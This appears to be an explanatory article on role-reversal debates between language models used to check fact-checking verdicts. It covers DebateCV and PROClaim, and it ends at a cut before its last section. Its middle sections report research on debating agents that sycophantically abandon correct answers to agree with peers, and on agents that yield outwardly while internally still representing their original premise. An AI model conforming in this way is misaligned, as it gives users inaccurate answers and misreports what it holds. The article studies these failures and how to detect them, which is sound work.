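# Role reversal in debates between language models as a check on fact-checking verdicts

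## Debate as a way to check claims, and what a role reversal changes

Role reversal is a check on automated fact-checking systems in which two language models (programs that generate text in answer to written instructions, called prompts) debate a factual claim. One model argues for the claim and the other against it, and a judge reads the debate and gives a verdict. A role reversal runs the debate again with the two debaters exchanged. If the verdict stays the same, the evidence may have decided it. If the verdict changes, it probably depended on who argued which side. How far either inference holds depends on exactly what the second debate exchanges, which differs between systems.

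### From a claim to a verdict

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a factual claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to settle it. One example is the claim that drinking strong liquor prevents COVID-19 infection, which appears in Weibo21, a public dataset of real and fake news items. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes the classical two-step procedure. First, a retriever searches a collection of documents for the few most relevant to the claim. Then a verifier reads the claim with those documents and predicts one of three labels: supports, refutes, or not enough information. For the liquor claim, the retriever might return a health agency's page on what strength of alcohol inactivates a virus, an interview with a doctor, and some posts by drinkers who stayed well.

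*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds an earlier step, in which the model splits a complex claim into sub-claims that can each be settled with evidence. The liquor claim contains at least two: that alcohol of that strength inactivates the virus, and that drinking it has this effect inside the body. Good evidence for the first does not support the second, so a verifier that treats them as one claim can reach the wrong verdict even when its documents are accurate.

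*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading single-model system that wrongly rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. The system relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, although it had also retrieved a more recent source that gave 52%. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as the input grew longer, and that the position of the relevant evidence within the prompt substantially affected the result. Verdicts are therefore somewhat sensitive to the order of the evidence even before a debate begins.

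He and colleagues looked to journalism for a remedy. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, holds what it calls "star chamber" sessions, in which fact-checkers challenge one another's assessments and look for flaws in how the evidence was interpreted. A debate between models is an attempt to automate this scrutiny.

### Two forms of debate

Researchers use the word "debate" loosely. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. For role reversal, the important division is whether the participants may change their answers. (A participant is usually called an agent, meaning a model that runs under a prompt for one particular job.)

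In the first form of debate, the models may change their answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers and wrote a new one, and the process repeated. On the liquor claim, three copies might begin with "refuted", "refuted" and "not enough information", and would probably agree after a round or two. Three agents debating for two rounds reached about 82% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67% for a single agent, and about 74% on biographical facts about computer scientists, compared with 66%.

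The agents almost always converged on a single answer. Du and colleagues called them relatively "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the reason. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. This is an early hint of premature consensus, where agents agree before the evidence or arguments justify it.

*Tool-MAD* (2026) applies free revision to fact verification. One agent searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. Each answers alone in the first round, then revises its answer after reading the other's last response. A judge decides only if the two still disagree after the final round.

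In the second form, each agent keeps the same side throughout. This form comes from outside fact-checking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. Irving and colleagues presented this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

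Fact-checking systems that use debate usually assign each debater a side. In DebateCV, a system by He and colleagues, one advocate must support the claim and another must refute it, both using the same evidence. The supporting side opens and the refuting side answers. A third agent, the moderator, sums up each round and ends the debate once the arguments stop changing. The moderator also acts as the judge and gives the verdict.

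In *Debate-to-Detect*, Han, Zheng and Tang (2025) ran the liquor claim through a more elaborate debate, with four debaters on each side and a panel of five judges. The supporting side opened with anecdotes and a misquoted doctor. The refuting side used the original interview to correct the quotation, and later cited World Health Organization figures on the concentration of ethanol that inactivates the virus. Each judge scored one criterion by dividing seven points between the sides. The supporting side lost narrowly on clarity, 3 to 4, and heavily on source reliability, 1 to 6. It lost 10 to 25 overall, and the system correctly labelled the claim fake.

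Both forms are common. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues extracted from their 141 studies, 52.3% settle the outcome collectively, mostly by a vote among the debaters, and 39.1% use a judge. Full role reversal requires debates with fixed sides. Agents that revise their positions freely have no assigned sides to swap, although an experimenter can still change the order in which they speak.

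### What the word "role" bundles together

Suppose that in a debate on the liquor claim the "Plaintiff" is model A, argues that liquor prevents infection, speaks first, and has a prompt telling it to behave like a confident trial lawyer. Four separate things are packed into that one role:

- the underlying model, A or B;
- the side it argues, supporting or refuting;
- its speaking position, first or second;
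- its persona or label, meaning the character, title or manner that the prompt gives it.

The model arguing a side, the speaking order and the side's title might each affect the judge. A more capable model may find better arguments for a bad case. The side that opens may frame the dispute, or the side that closes may benefit because its argument is the last the judge reads. A title such as "Plaintiff" or "Affirmative" may also carry associations.

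Published systems combine the four in different ways. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a sceptic, a lenient defender and a domain expert examine the same claim and evidence. All three are GPT-5.5 Chat and differ only in their prompts. Motger and colleagues use "role" for an agent's function, such as debater or judge, and treat the side it argues as part of its "persona", along with background and personality. "Switching roles" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

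An instruction to swap roles is ambiguous in practice because it doesn't specify whether the speaking position stays with the side or with the model. If it stays with the side, the supporting advocate always opens. Model B takes over the case for the claim, along with the first turn and the title of Plaintiff, and only the models have changed places. If it stays with the model, model A speaks first in both debates, for the claim and then against it. The refuting side then opens the second debate, so the reversal changes both which model argues each side and which side speaks first. Personas raise the same problem. A courtroom title normally stays with the side, but a prompt that makes model A stubborn may still apply to model A when it switches sides.

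Experiments can separate these components. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both advocates and had them write each round simultaneously. Every debate was presented in both orders, so 100 pairs of opposing statements produced 200 debates. The arguments were identical in the two versions, so any difference in a judge's answers beyond chance came from the order of reading.

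Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, changed the speaking order, placing a stronger model either before or after two weaker ones. Later speakers respond to what came earlier, so changing the order also changes the arguments.

Irving and colleagues recognized that their game treats the first and second speakers differently. They suggested simultaneous statements, or bonus points for the disadvantaged speaker, as in the board game Go. They also suggested holding a second debate with the speaking order reversed and having the human judge which agent did better overall. In *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026), the two models in the PROClaim system instead swap the roles of Plaintiff and Defense and argue the claim again.

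In many systems, swapping the models would accomplish nothing. Motger and colleagues found that 81.5% of debate designs use the same underlying model for every agent. If A and B are copies with the same settings, and each side keeps its title and turns, swapping them repeats the original debate, and any change in the verdict is due to chance. According to the same review, researchers rarely control speaking order.

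### A simple additive model

A little arithmetic shows what each kind of reversal can detect. Let the judge's leaning be a number, positive if the judge leans towards "supported" and negative if it leans towards "refuted". (A judge that can also answer "not enough information" would do so in a band around zero.) The scores in Han and colleagues' liquor debate convert easily: 10 points against 25, out of 35, is a leaning of (10 − 25)/35, or about −0.43. Now suppose that the leaning is a sum of four parts:

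leaning = e + m + o + p

Here e is the contribution of the evidence, m is the effect of having model A rather than model B on the supporting side, o is the effect of the supporting side speaking first, and p is the effect of the personas or labels attached to the two sides. Swapping a component between the sides changes the sign of its effect, so if only the models change places, the leaning becomes e − m + o + p.

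The following numbers are invented. For the liquor claim, let e = −0.2, because the evidence points weakly but correctly towards "refuted". Let m = +0.1, because model A is slightly more persuasive, and let o = +0.4, because this judge strongly favours whichever side opens. Labels have no effect, so p = 0. Two models and two speaking orders give four possible debates.

| Debate | Argues for the claim | Opens | Sum | Leaning | Verdict |
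|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Model A | Supporting side | −0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 | +0.3 | Supported |
| Models exchanged | Model B | Supporting side | −0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4 | +0.1 | Supported |
| Order exchanged | Model A | Refuting side | −0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 | −0.5 | Refuted |
| Both exchanged | Model B | Refuting side | −0.2 − 0.1 − 0.4 | −0.7 | Refuted |

A system that swaps only the models compares the first two rows. Both debates wrongly end in "supported" because the supporting side opened each time, so their agreement hides the error. A system that also swaps the speaking order compares the first row with the last. The leaning changes from +0.3 to −0.7 and the verdict flips, which reveals the problem.

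Let d be the total of the effects that a reversal exchanges, and b the total of the effects it leaves in place. The original debate has a leaning of b + d and the reversed debate b − d, so the verdicts differ only if d is larger than b in absolute size. If only the models are exchanged, d is 0.1 and b is +0.2, which is the evidence plus the order effect. If the order is exchanged too, d is 0.5 and b is −0.2, which is the evidence alone. Agreement between the two debates therefore shows that the exchanged effects are smaller than the rest, which may include a large bias that the reversal does not change. How much confidence agreement deserves depends on how often both debates are wrong together.

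A flip does not separate the effect of the models, m, from the effect of the speaking order, o. Half the difference between the leanings in the first and last rows is 0.5, which is m and o combined, and those two debates are not enough to show that the order contributed 0.4 and the models 0.1. An experimenter needs all four debates in the table to separate them. Three would be enough if the effects were certain to add, but the fourth is the only test of whether they do. In the table they add by construction, so exchanging the models lowers the leaning by 0.2 whichever side opens. Even four debates would not separate the label effect from the evidence, because the labels stay the same in all of them. Separating that effect as well would take eight debates.

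The effects of model and speaking order need not add. A strong model may gain a lot from speaking first and little from speaking second, in which case m has no single value. Xu and colleagues found that model, order and persona interact in this way. A stronger model lost influence when it spoke after weaker ones, and a prompt that made it less agreeable restored some of that influence.

The evidence can also change between the two debates if advocates search for it as they argue. In DebateCV, by contrast, both advocates argue from one fixed set of documents. Even with the same evidence, a model's output can vary from run to run. Han and colleagues had their debaters generate text with some randomness to promote diversity, and under such settings an unchanged debate can produce a different verdict the second time. The rate at which verdicts flip after a role reversal should therefore be compared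 with the rate at which they flip when the same debate is rerun unchanged.

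## How debating models come to agree too early

Role reversal treats agreement between two debates as a sign that the evidence decided the verdict. Agreement among the models within one debate may not be such a sign, because the models may defer to each other, copy an answer, share the same training, or join an early majority. Most experiments on early agreement used debates in which models could change their answers to multiple-choice or arithmetic questions with known answers. The rates they found therefore don't apply directly to claim verification, though the causes may be the same.

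### Deference, copying and common training

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing too readily, and training on human feedback can encourage it. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, extended the idea to debates, where they call an agent sycophantic if it puts harmony with another agent ahead of its task. They ran five-round debates between two or three agents on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The agents were copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, or a mixture.

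Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, is how often a debate fails to bring every agent to the right answer when the agents at first disagreed and at least one was right. For two copies of Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 81.7%, and the pair scored 83.6% overall, below the 85.5% of a single Qwen. The rate overstates premature consensus because it also counts debates that ended with the agents still divided.

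To find the cause, Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the debates and score each agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100. The score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. This correlation is suggestive, but an agent that drops a correct answer for a weak reason will look sycophantic whatever the cause. A more direct test used eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that avoids conflict. Pairs of Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers, but accuracy varied only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all combinations, so prompting agents to be agreeable did only a little harm in this experiment.

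Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the influence of peers from the effect of answering again. They ran ten copies of one small model for three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning before revising. In one control condition, each agent revised alone, and in another, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems.

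On difficult questions in science, logic and accounting, 90.1% of Qwen2.5-7B agents gave the most common answer after debating, and the team's vote was right 60.7% of the time. When agents revised their answers alone, agreement was 81.7% and accuracy was 66.7%. Most of the agreement therefore arose without communication, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Reading each other's answers raised agreement by 8.4 points and lowered accuracy by 6 points.

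After debate, 85.5% of these agents' answers matched the most common peer answer from the previous round. Some of those agents may have reached the same answer independently. Even when agents saw only two peers, the rate was 77.2%. Agents also leaned towards the most confident peer, but the prompt always listed that peer first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of confidence from that of position. Changing the order of the list might weaken this tendency, but it would not change the size of the majority.

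Peer influence can also reduce agreement. On arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, Ministral-3-8B agents that held a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' text, and agreement fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. The text seems to have disrupted the agents' answers more than it moved them toward their peers' answers. Some of this may result from limiting each answer to 350 tokens (word fragments). When Bertalanič and Fortuna tried the same limit on the science questions, 82.2% of Ministral's answers were unreadable.

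When Ministral agents debated arithmetic problems, at least one had the right answer on 53.0% of them, but the vote selected it on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. Debate doesn't explain the whole gap, because agents working alone produced the right answer on 67.0% of problems and voted for it on 48.3%, a gap of 18.7 points.

### How a majority locks in

A small initial preference can grow into near-unanimity if each agent gives enough weight to the others. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, modelled this with equations that physicists use for magnets. Code one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and let m be the group's average. For identical agents, and leaving out random variation, the average in the next round is

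m(next) = tanh[(λz·m + h) / T]

Here λ is how strongly an agent follows others, z is how many others it sees, h is its own leaning, and T is the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. A small leaning stays small when λz/T is below about 1, but reinforces itself when λz/T is higher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h/T is 0.05, so that agents answering alone split about 52.5 to 47.5. If λz/T is 0.5, the average settles near 0.10, a split of 55 to 45. If λz/T is 2, the average rises from 0.05 to 0.15, 0.33, 0.62 and 0.86 in successive rounds. It settles near 0.96, a split of 98 to 2, even though the agents have learned nothing new between rounds. In groups of three to ten agents, random variation makes the change gradual instead of a sharp threshold.

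Okawa found the predicted pattern both in debates with no right answer, such as a choice between two neutral symbols, and in more realistic tasks. In one realistic task, copies of a model debated which of two chatbot responses was better. At low temperature, the copies settled into a biased consensus within one or two rounds. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents came to favour responses that GPT-3.5 had written, and they agreed less with human judgments.

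Mixing different models weakened the lock-in. As Okawa varied the initial bias, groups of three copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5. A group with one of each ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Models differ in how strongly they conform and which way they lean, so their responses partly cancel. These questions had no right answer, so the experiment shows weaker consensus but cannot show whether mixing models affects accuracy.

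Yao and colleagues did measure accuracy in their debates, where the benefit of mixing is much less clear. The table gives their results for debates without a judge, with the disagreement collapse rate in brackets.

| Agents | MMLU-Pro accuracy | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.6% (62.7%) | 83.6% (81.7%) |
| Two Llama | 62.0% (62.1%) | 83.7% (86.4%) |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 65.8% (55.3%) | 81.0% (80.4%) |
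| Three Qwen | 72.1% (31.7%) | 85.6% (43.4%) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0% (27.5%) | 85.9% (43.3%) |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 70.4% (33.3%) | 84.9% (51.6%) |

The mixed pair had lower collapse rates than either matched pair but was the least accurate on CommonsenseQA. Replacing one of three Qwen agents with a Llama improved accuracy by less than a point on either test, a gain that could be due to chance. Adding a third agent to a pair helped far more.

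### When changing an answer is justified

An agent that reads a better argument should change its answer, so a high rate of switching doesn't by itself show a fault. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted changes for better and for worse. In 6,925 debates between three copies of one model, a correct initial majority became wrong 253 times. Keeping the initial majority in every debate would have prevented 251 such collapses but lost 804 corrections across the 6,525 debates in this test.

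The balance between collapses prevented and corrections lost depends on the models. In a separate set of 1,255 debates with many collapses, restoring the initial majority whenever it changed in the first round would have prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. About 59% of all collapses began in that round. But early disagreement also preceded corrections, so it is a poor signal for stopping a debate.

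Li and colleagues also compared debate with private revision, but their result conflicts with Bertalanič and Fortuna's. In all eleven tests of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, private revision produced fewer correct answers than debate, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Much of the conflict may come from how ties are scored. Across twelve repeated multiple-choice settings, private revision scored 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than debate when a tied vote counted as wrong, but between 1.6 points lower and 0.4 points higher when a tie earned partial credit. The studies also differ in team size and models, so neither settles whether debate is better than private revision.

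Counting corrections and collapses doesn't explain why an agent switched. To test this, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents answer MMLU-Pro questions independently. Where the agents disagreed, each answered again under three parallel conditions: after reflecting alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing those answers with their reasoning. This gave 5,200 agent–question pairs.

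An agent that changed its answer when alone was unstable, and its peers may have had nothing to do with the change. An agent that kept its answer when alone but switched after seeing only a peer's answer, without the reasoning, showed what Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. The closest case to persuasion is an agent that kept its answer in both situations and switched only after reading the reasoning.

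| When the agent changed | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reflecting alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only with peers present, after seeing bare answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Without any peer influence, 37% of the pairs changed. Of the 3,277 that were stable alone, 29.3% changed when a peer gave only an answer. These categories are somewhat noisy because each situation was run once and GPT-4o's responses vary even when nothing else changes. On another test, 22.4% of pairs of responses from identical, independent calls disagreed.

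Reasoning persuaded some agents, but it produced slightly more new errors than corrections. Corrections were limited partly because 49.2% of the agents that were wrong and stable had no peer with the right answer. When a peer did have it, wrong agents adopted it about 33% of the time, while correct agents adopted a wrong answer about 24% of the time, after adjusting for how many peers supported the original answer. Reading the reasoning raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions to 45.9%, from 42.2% when agents reflected alone, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% accurate either way.

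Hao and colleagues then told the agents most likely to switch answers that they should think more independently. This reduced both harmful and helpful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Without some way to check who is right, agents told to resist their peers reject good reasons along with bad ones.

### Yielding while still representing the original premise

An agent can also change its stated answer while part of the reasoning behind the earlier one remains inside the model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this using questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, a model has to identify Spain to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. The agent first answered alone, then answered again after scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome.

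As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou used a technique called the Jacobian lens to translate its internal activity into words that the model was disposed to produce. Among agents that had yielded to three peers, the original intermediate fact appeared in the top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated one, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma-4-E4B. The difference was only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but it rose to 25 when the transcript hid the agent's own earlier answer. The fact can therefore come from the question alone, without the agent rereading its earlier answer.

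Artificially strengthening the original premise inside the two Qwen models brought some agents back to their first answer. It did not do this in Gemma, and it had no effect in Llama when the earlier answer was visible. Ni and Zou stress that a model that represents a premise does not necessarily believe it. In the first round of free debates, votes read from the models' internal activity were no more accurate than the answers the models stated. The experiment shows, however, that counting the agents that changed their answers can overstate how far they were persuaded.

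Hiding a model's first answer from it also had a large effect on how often it yielded. Qwen3.5-4B yielded on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer and on 89% when it could not. Llama's rate fell from 90% to 71% when its answer was hidden. Designers of systems that run a second debate must also decide how much of the first to show each model, and that choice could affect the outcome whichever side the model argues.

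### Where early agreement moves when sides are fixed

Advocates with fixed sides are told not to concede, which blocks most of these routes to early agreement. In *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, Lo, Shalin and Garrett (2026) present the adversarial structure of their fact-checking system as a remedy for confirmation bias and groupthink, and report that it contributed to accuracy. But the system still has to settle on one verdict, so premature consensus can arise instead in the evidence, in the rule that ends the debate, or among the judges.

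Two advocates can disagree strongly while relying on documents that all repeat the same mistake. The trained DebateCV system of He and colleagues reached 83.4% accuracy when both advocates received documents selected by human fact-checkers, and 72.0% when the documents came from an automatic search. Exchanging the advocates could help if one model overlooks a decisive document that the other notices, but it cannot supply a document that the search missed. If the advocates run their own searches, the second debate may bring in new evidence, although both models could still search the same one-sided sources.

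DebateCV's moderator ends the debate when the arguments stop changing, which may mean only that neither advocate can produce a new one. Reversing the roles could produce a new argument before that point, because a different model now argues each side. If both models produce the same few arguments, the second debate will stop in the same place. Adding rounds isn't a simple remedy, because DebateCV's untrained moderator made more errors in longer debates, though harder claims may also take longer to debate.

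Systems that let agents revise their answers can have a rule that settles the verdict as soon as agents agree. *Tool-MAD*, for example, skips the judge once its two agents agree. *More Debate, Same Evidence* gives the sceptic a veto, but a two-agent majority takes effect first, so the sceptic cannot overturn the verdict when the other two agents accept the claim. Swapping the underlying models between agents would not change this, since all three use the same model. The veto would have an effect only if the rule were changed.

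Yao and colleagues found that adding a judge to two-agent debates helped. For two copies of Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the collapse rate fell from 81.7% to 41.3%. Part of that fall occurred because a judge always picks an answer, which leaves no unresolved disagreements to count. The judge still chose wrongly in about two-fifths of the cases where one debater was right. Several judges with the same bias would make many of these mistakes together. Chowdhury and colleagues found that higher agreement among PROClaim's judges came with lower accuracy.

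Role reversal can reveal a judge's bias toward one of the advocates, but it can miss a bias about the claim itself. If a judge prefers text written by its own model, as in Okawa's GPT-3.5 groups, swapping the advocates moves that preference to the other side, and the verdict may flip. If the judge tends to believe confident health claims, or to reject claims in general, the bias favors the same side after the swap, and both debates can end in the same wrong verdict.

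A judge can also err by not choosing a side. He and colleagues used a dataset with two neutral labels, one for insufficient evidence and one for conflicting or selectively chosen evidence. Among claims whose correct label was something else, their untrained moderator wrongly answered "not enough evidence" for 9.4% and "conflicting evidence" for 26.2%. A single model without a debate made these errors for 4.5% and 12.6%. The debate still improved overall accuracy, but hearing two firm cases apparently made the moderator reluctant to contradict either. He and colleagues suggest that this is a form of conformity to both advocates at once.

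A neutral verdict is sometimes right. On a claim that an Australian state premier had sold water rights to China, both advocates relied on speculation, and the moderator correctly answered "not enough evidence". It is hard to tell such cases from those where the moderator gives that answer by default. Training the moderator on synthetic debates cut the two error rates to 2.0% and 1.5%. It also raised accuracy from 46.0% to 65.0% when the advocates had no evidence, so the moderator probably learned some of the dataset's usual labels as well as how to weigh arguments.

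Role reversal is poor at detecting a judge that defaults to a neutral verdict. In the invented liquor debate from the previous section, without any order effect, the evidence contributes −0.2 and the choice of model adds or subtracts 0.1, so the two debates have leanings of −0.1 and −0.3. A judge that answers "not enough information" between −0.15 and 0.15 gives a neutral verdict in the first debate and "refuted" in the second, and this disagreement exposes the problem. A more reluctant judge, neutral between −0.35 and 0.35, gives the same wrong verdict in both. Detecting that judge requires testing it on claims with known labels, where it would give neutral verdicts too often.

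## PROClaim: the same claim debated twice with the advocates exchanged

PROClaim, a fact-checking system by Chowdhury and colleagues, stages claim verification as a trial. A "Plaintiff" argues for the claim, a "Defense" argues against it, a "Court" presides, and a panel of three judges gives the verdict. Before the panel votes, the two advocates switch roles and debate the claim again, to test whether their arguments rest on the evidence or only on the sides they were assigned.

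One published case shows the whole procedure. The claim is "Heart muscle cell damage is not an associated condition among hospitalized COVID-19 patients", and the correct label is "refuted". It comes from *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from news reports and the scientific articles they cite. Annotators wrote the refuted claims by changing supported ones to mean the opposite, which probably explains the awkward "is not". They were told to avoid such words, but about a third of the refuted claims contain "not" or "no", compared with about a tenth of the supported ones. A judge could therefore lean towards "refuted" from the wording alone, and exchanging the advocates would not remove that bias. Because of the wording, the supporting side also has the odd task of arguing that something is absent.

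### Premises and admitted evidence

PROClaim first splits the claim into premises that would have to hold for it to be true. For the heart claim, the model that does this listed seven. One was that hospitalized patients with and without COVID-19 have similar levels of cardiac biomarkers, substances in the blood that indicate heart damage. Another was that autopsies of COVID-19 patients show no such damage. The first premise on the list would count against the claim instead of supporting it, because it states that these patients do have biomarkers indicating damage.

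The list also contains two readings of "associated". The claim is false under the first if heart damage occurs in a significant number of these patients, and under the second only if the damage is more common in them than in comparable patients without COVID-19. Much of the later debate is about this difference.

The system then searches a fixed collection of COVID-19 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It retrieves five documents for the claim as a whole and searches again for each premise. It also searches separately for supporting and refuting evidence, which offers some protection against a one-sided set of documents.

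An arbiter model scores each document from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and the system multiplies the two scores to get a weight. It admits documents with a weight above 0.5 and marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed. A perfectly relevant document with a credibility of 0.4 would be disputed. For the heart claim, the system admitted 21 documents, with weights from 0.54 to 0.81, and marked two as disputed.

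### Rounds of argument

Chowdhury and colleagues assigned the main jobs to five models.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Plaintiff (supporting side) in the first debate | GPT-5 mini |
| Defense (refuting side) in the first debate | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Court | Qwen3-235B |
| Splitting the claim; criticizing each round | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Expert witness | Hermes-3-405B |
| Judges on the panel | DeepSeek-R1, Hermes-3-405B, Qwen3-235B |

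Neither advocate sits on the panel, which is meant to keep arguing and judging independent. But every judge has already had another role in the same case. DeepSeek-R1, for example, criticizes each round and then reads those criticisms when it judges.

At the start of a round, each advocate names a gap in the evidence. Another model turns that gap into a search query, which the Court refines before the search runs. Each search can contribute at most three documents to the evidence pool. The system gives each new document a novelty score and rejects those that score below 0.20. The score is 1 minus the document's similarity to the closest document already in the pool.

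The Plaintiff then argues, the Defense answers, and either may ask the Court for an expert witness. Afterwards each advocate grades its own logic, novelty and rebuttal from 0 to 1, and the system combines the grades as 0.4 × logic + 0.3 × novelty + 0.3 × rebuttal. Each advocate also names evidence it still needs, which influences its next search. The critic grades both sides separately and can declare the debate resolved.

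In the heart case, GPT-5 mini opened for the claim. It argued that troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, rises in many severe illnesses. It also cited studies that found similar rates of heart injury in patients with and without COVID-19 in the same hospitals. This argument supports the claim only on the second reading of "associated". On the first reading it counts against the claim, because COVID-19 patients still have heart injury even if other patients have it equally often.

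DeepSeek-V3.2 answered with autopsy studies that found dead heart muscle cells and inflammation, and with studies linking raised troponin to worse outcomes. The Plaintiff then asked for a cardiologist to testify. Hermes-3 played the cardiologist and contradicted the Plaintiff, concluding that heart damage was associated with COVID-19 in hospitalized patients.

A debate can end in four ways, within a limit of ten rounds:

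- the advocates' combined self-assessment changes by less than 0.05 from one round to the next;
- the critic declares the debate resolved;
- the average novelty of retrieved documents falls below 0.10 over two consecutive searches;
- the Court decides that both sides have had enough opportunity to argue.

The first rule ended 49.7% of the 360 debates, and the last ended 40.8%. Like DebateCV's stopping rule, the first rule can end a debate before a decisive argument appears. For the heart claim, GPT-5 mini graded itself 0.633 and then 0.730, while DeepSeek-V3.2 graded itself 0.550 both times. Their total rose by 0.097, so the debate continued to a third round, where the Court ended it.

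### What the second debate exchanges

After the first debate, the program that runs PROClaim clears the debate's history and resets the evidence to the 21 exhibits admitted at the start. GPT-5 mini becomes the Defense and DeepSeek-V3.2 the Plaintiff. The new debate on the heart claim could last up to two rounds, although elsewhere Chowdhury and colleagues say second debates typically last two to three.

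This reversal exchanges only the underlying model, one of the four components of a role. As the paper's Algorithm 1 is written, the supporting advocate speaks first in every round, and the second debate repeats that loop with the two models swapped, so the supporting side opens both debates. The courtroom persona also stays with its side, because whichever model argues for the claim receives the Plaintiff's prompt. In the additive model used earlier for the liquor claim, only m changes sign, so a bias towards the opening side or the title of Plaintiff remains in both debates.

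Exchanging the models can still matter, partly because their beliefs can affect how persuasively they argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' prior beliefs on subjective questions before having them debate, and found that they were more persuasive when their assigned side matched those beliefs. If GPT-5 mini believed the heart claim and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not, both would argue for what they believed in the first debate and against it in the second, so both would be less persuasive in the second. If both models thought the claim false, the side arguing against it would have the advantage in both debates. On a factual question this may help the correct side, but it helps the wrong side when the models share a mistaken belief.

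Restoring the original exhibits removes any documents added during the first debate, but the advocates search again as they argue. In the second debate on the heart claim, GPT-5 mini cited a "Source 31", although the restored pool held only 21 exhibits, so it was probably using a newly found document. An argument in the second debate could therefore be better because it draws on a better document, regardless of which model makes the argument.

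### One panel, one verdict

According to Algorithm 1, each judge on the panel receives the records of both debates. However, the judges' prompt has separate places for the Plaintiff's arguments, the Defense's arguments and the admitted evidence, but includes the reversal only as a summary under a single heading. The judges may therefore see the first debate in much more detail than the second.

Each judge scores the strength of the evidence, the validity of the arguments and their scientific reliability from 0 to 10, then answers "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The majority answer becomes the verdict. If all three judges give different answers, DeepSeek-R1's answer is used.

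This procedure produces one verdict for the two debates together, so PROClaim never measures verdict consistency. That would mean checking whether the panel reaches the same verdict when GPT-5 mini argues for the claim as when DeepSeek-V3.2 does. The check would require three more judgments per claim, because each judge would have to rule on the two debates separately.

A combined verdict might still reduce the model effect. In the additive model, a judge that weighted the two debates equally would reach their average, e + o + p, which doesn't include the model effect. If the judge gave the first debate three times the weight of the second, half of the model effect would remain. PROClaim's prompt sets no weights, so how much of the effect cancels in practice is unknown.

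On the heart claim, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 correctly voted "not supported", while Hermes-3 voted "supported". Earlier in the same case, Hermes-3 had testified as the expert witness that the evidence did not support the claim. The change of prompt, the longer record or chance could each explain the reversal.

Another asymmetry remains after the reversal. When Chowdhury and colleagues compare verdicts with the dataset's labels, they count "inconclusive" as "supported". They justify this by the presumption of innocence, treating the refuting side as the prosecution and letting a claim stand unless that side proves its case. A claim therefore passes if the panel casts one vote for "supported" and two for "inconclusive", or if every vote is "inconclusive". The courtroom titles suggest the opposite arrangement, because PROClaim's Plaintiff argues for the claim, and in an ordinary civil case the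 plaintiff carries the burden of proof.

Under this rule, if most of the judges on the panel defaulted to a neutral answer, PROClaim would accept false claims as supported, whichever model argued for them. PROClaim uses the rule partly because it was tested only on claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted". Outside such a test, some claims lack sufficient evidence, and treating them as supported would be a mistake.

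### What a high consistency score means

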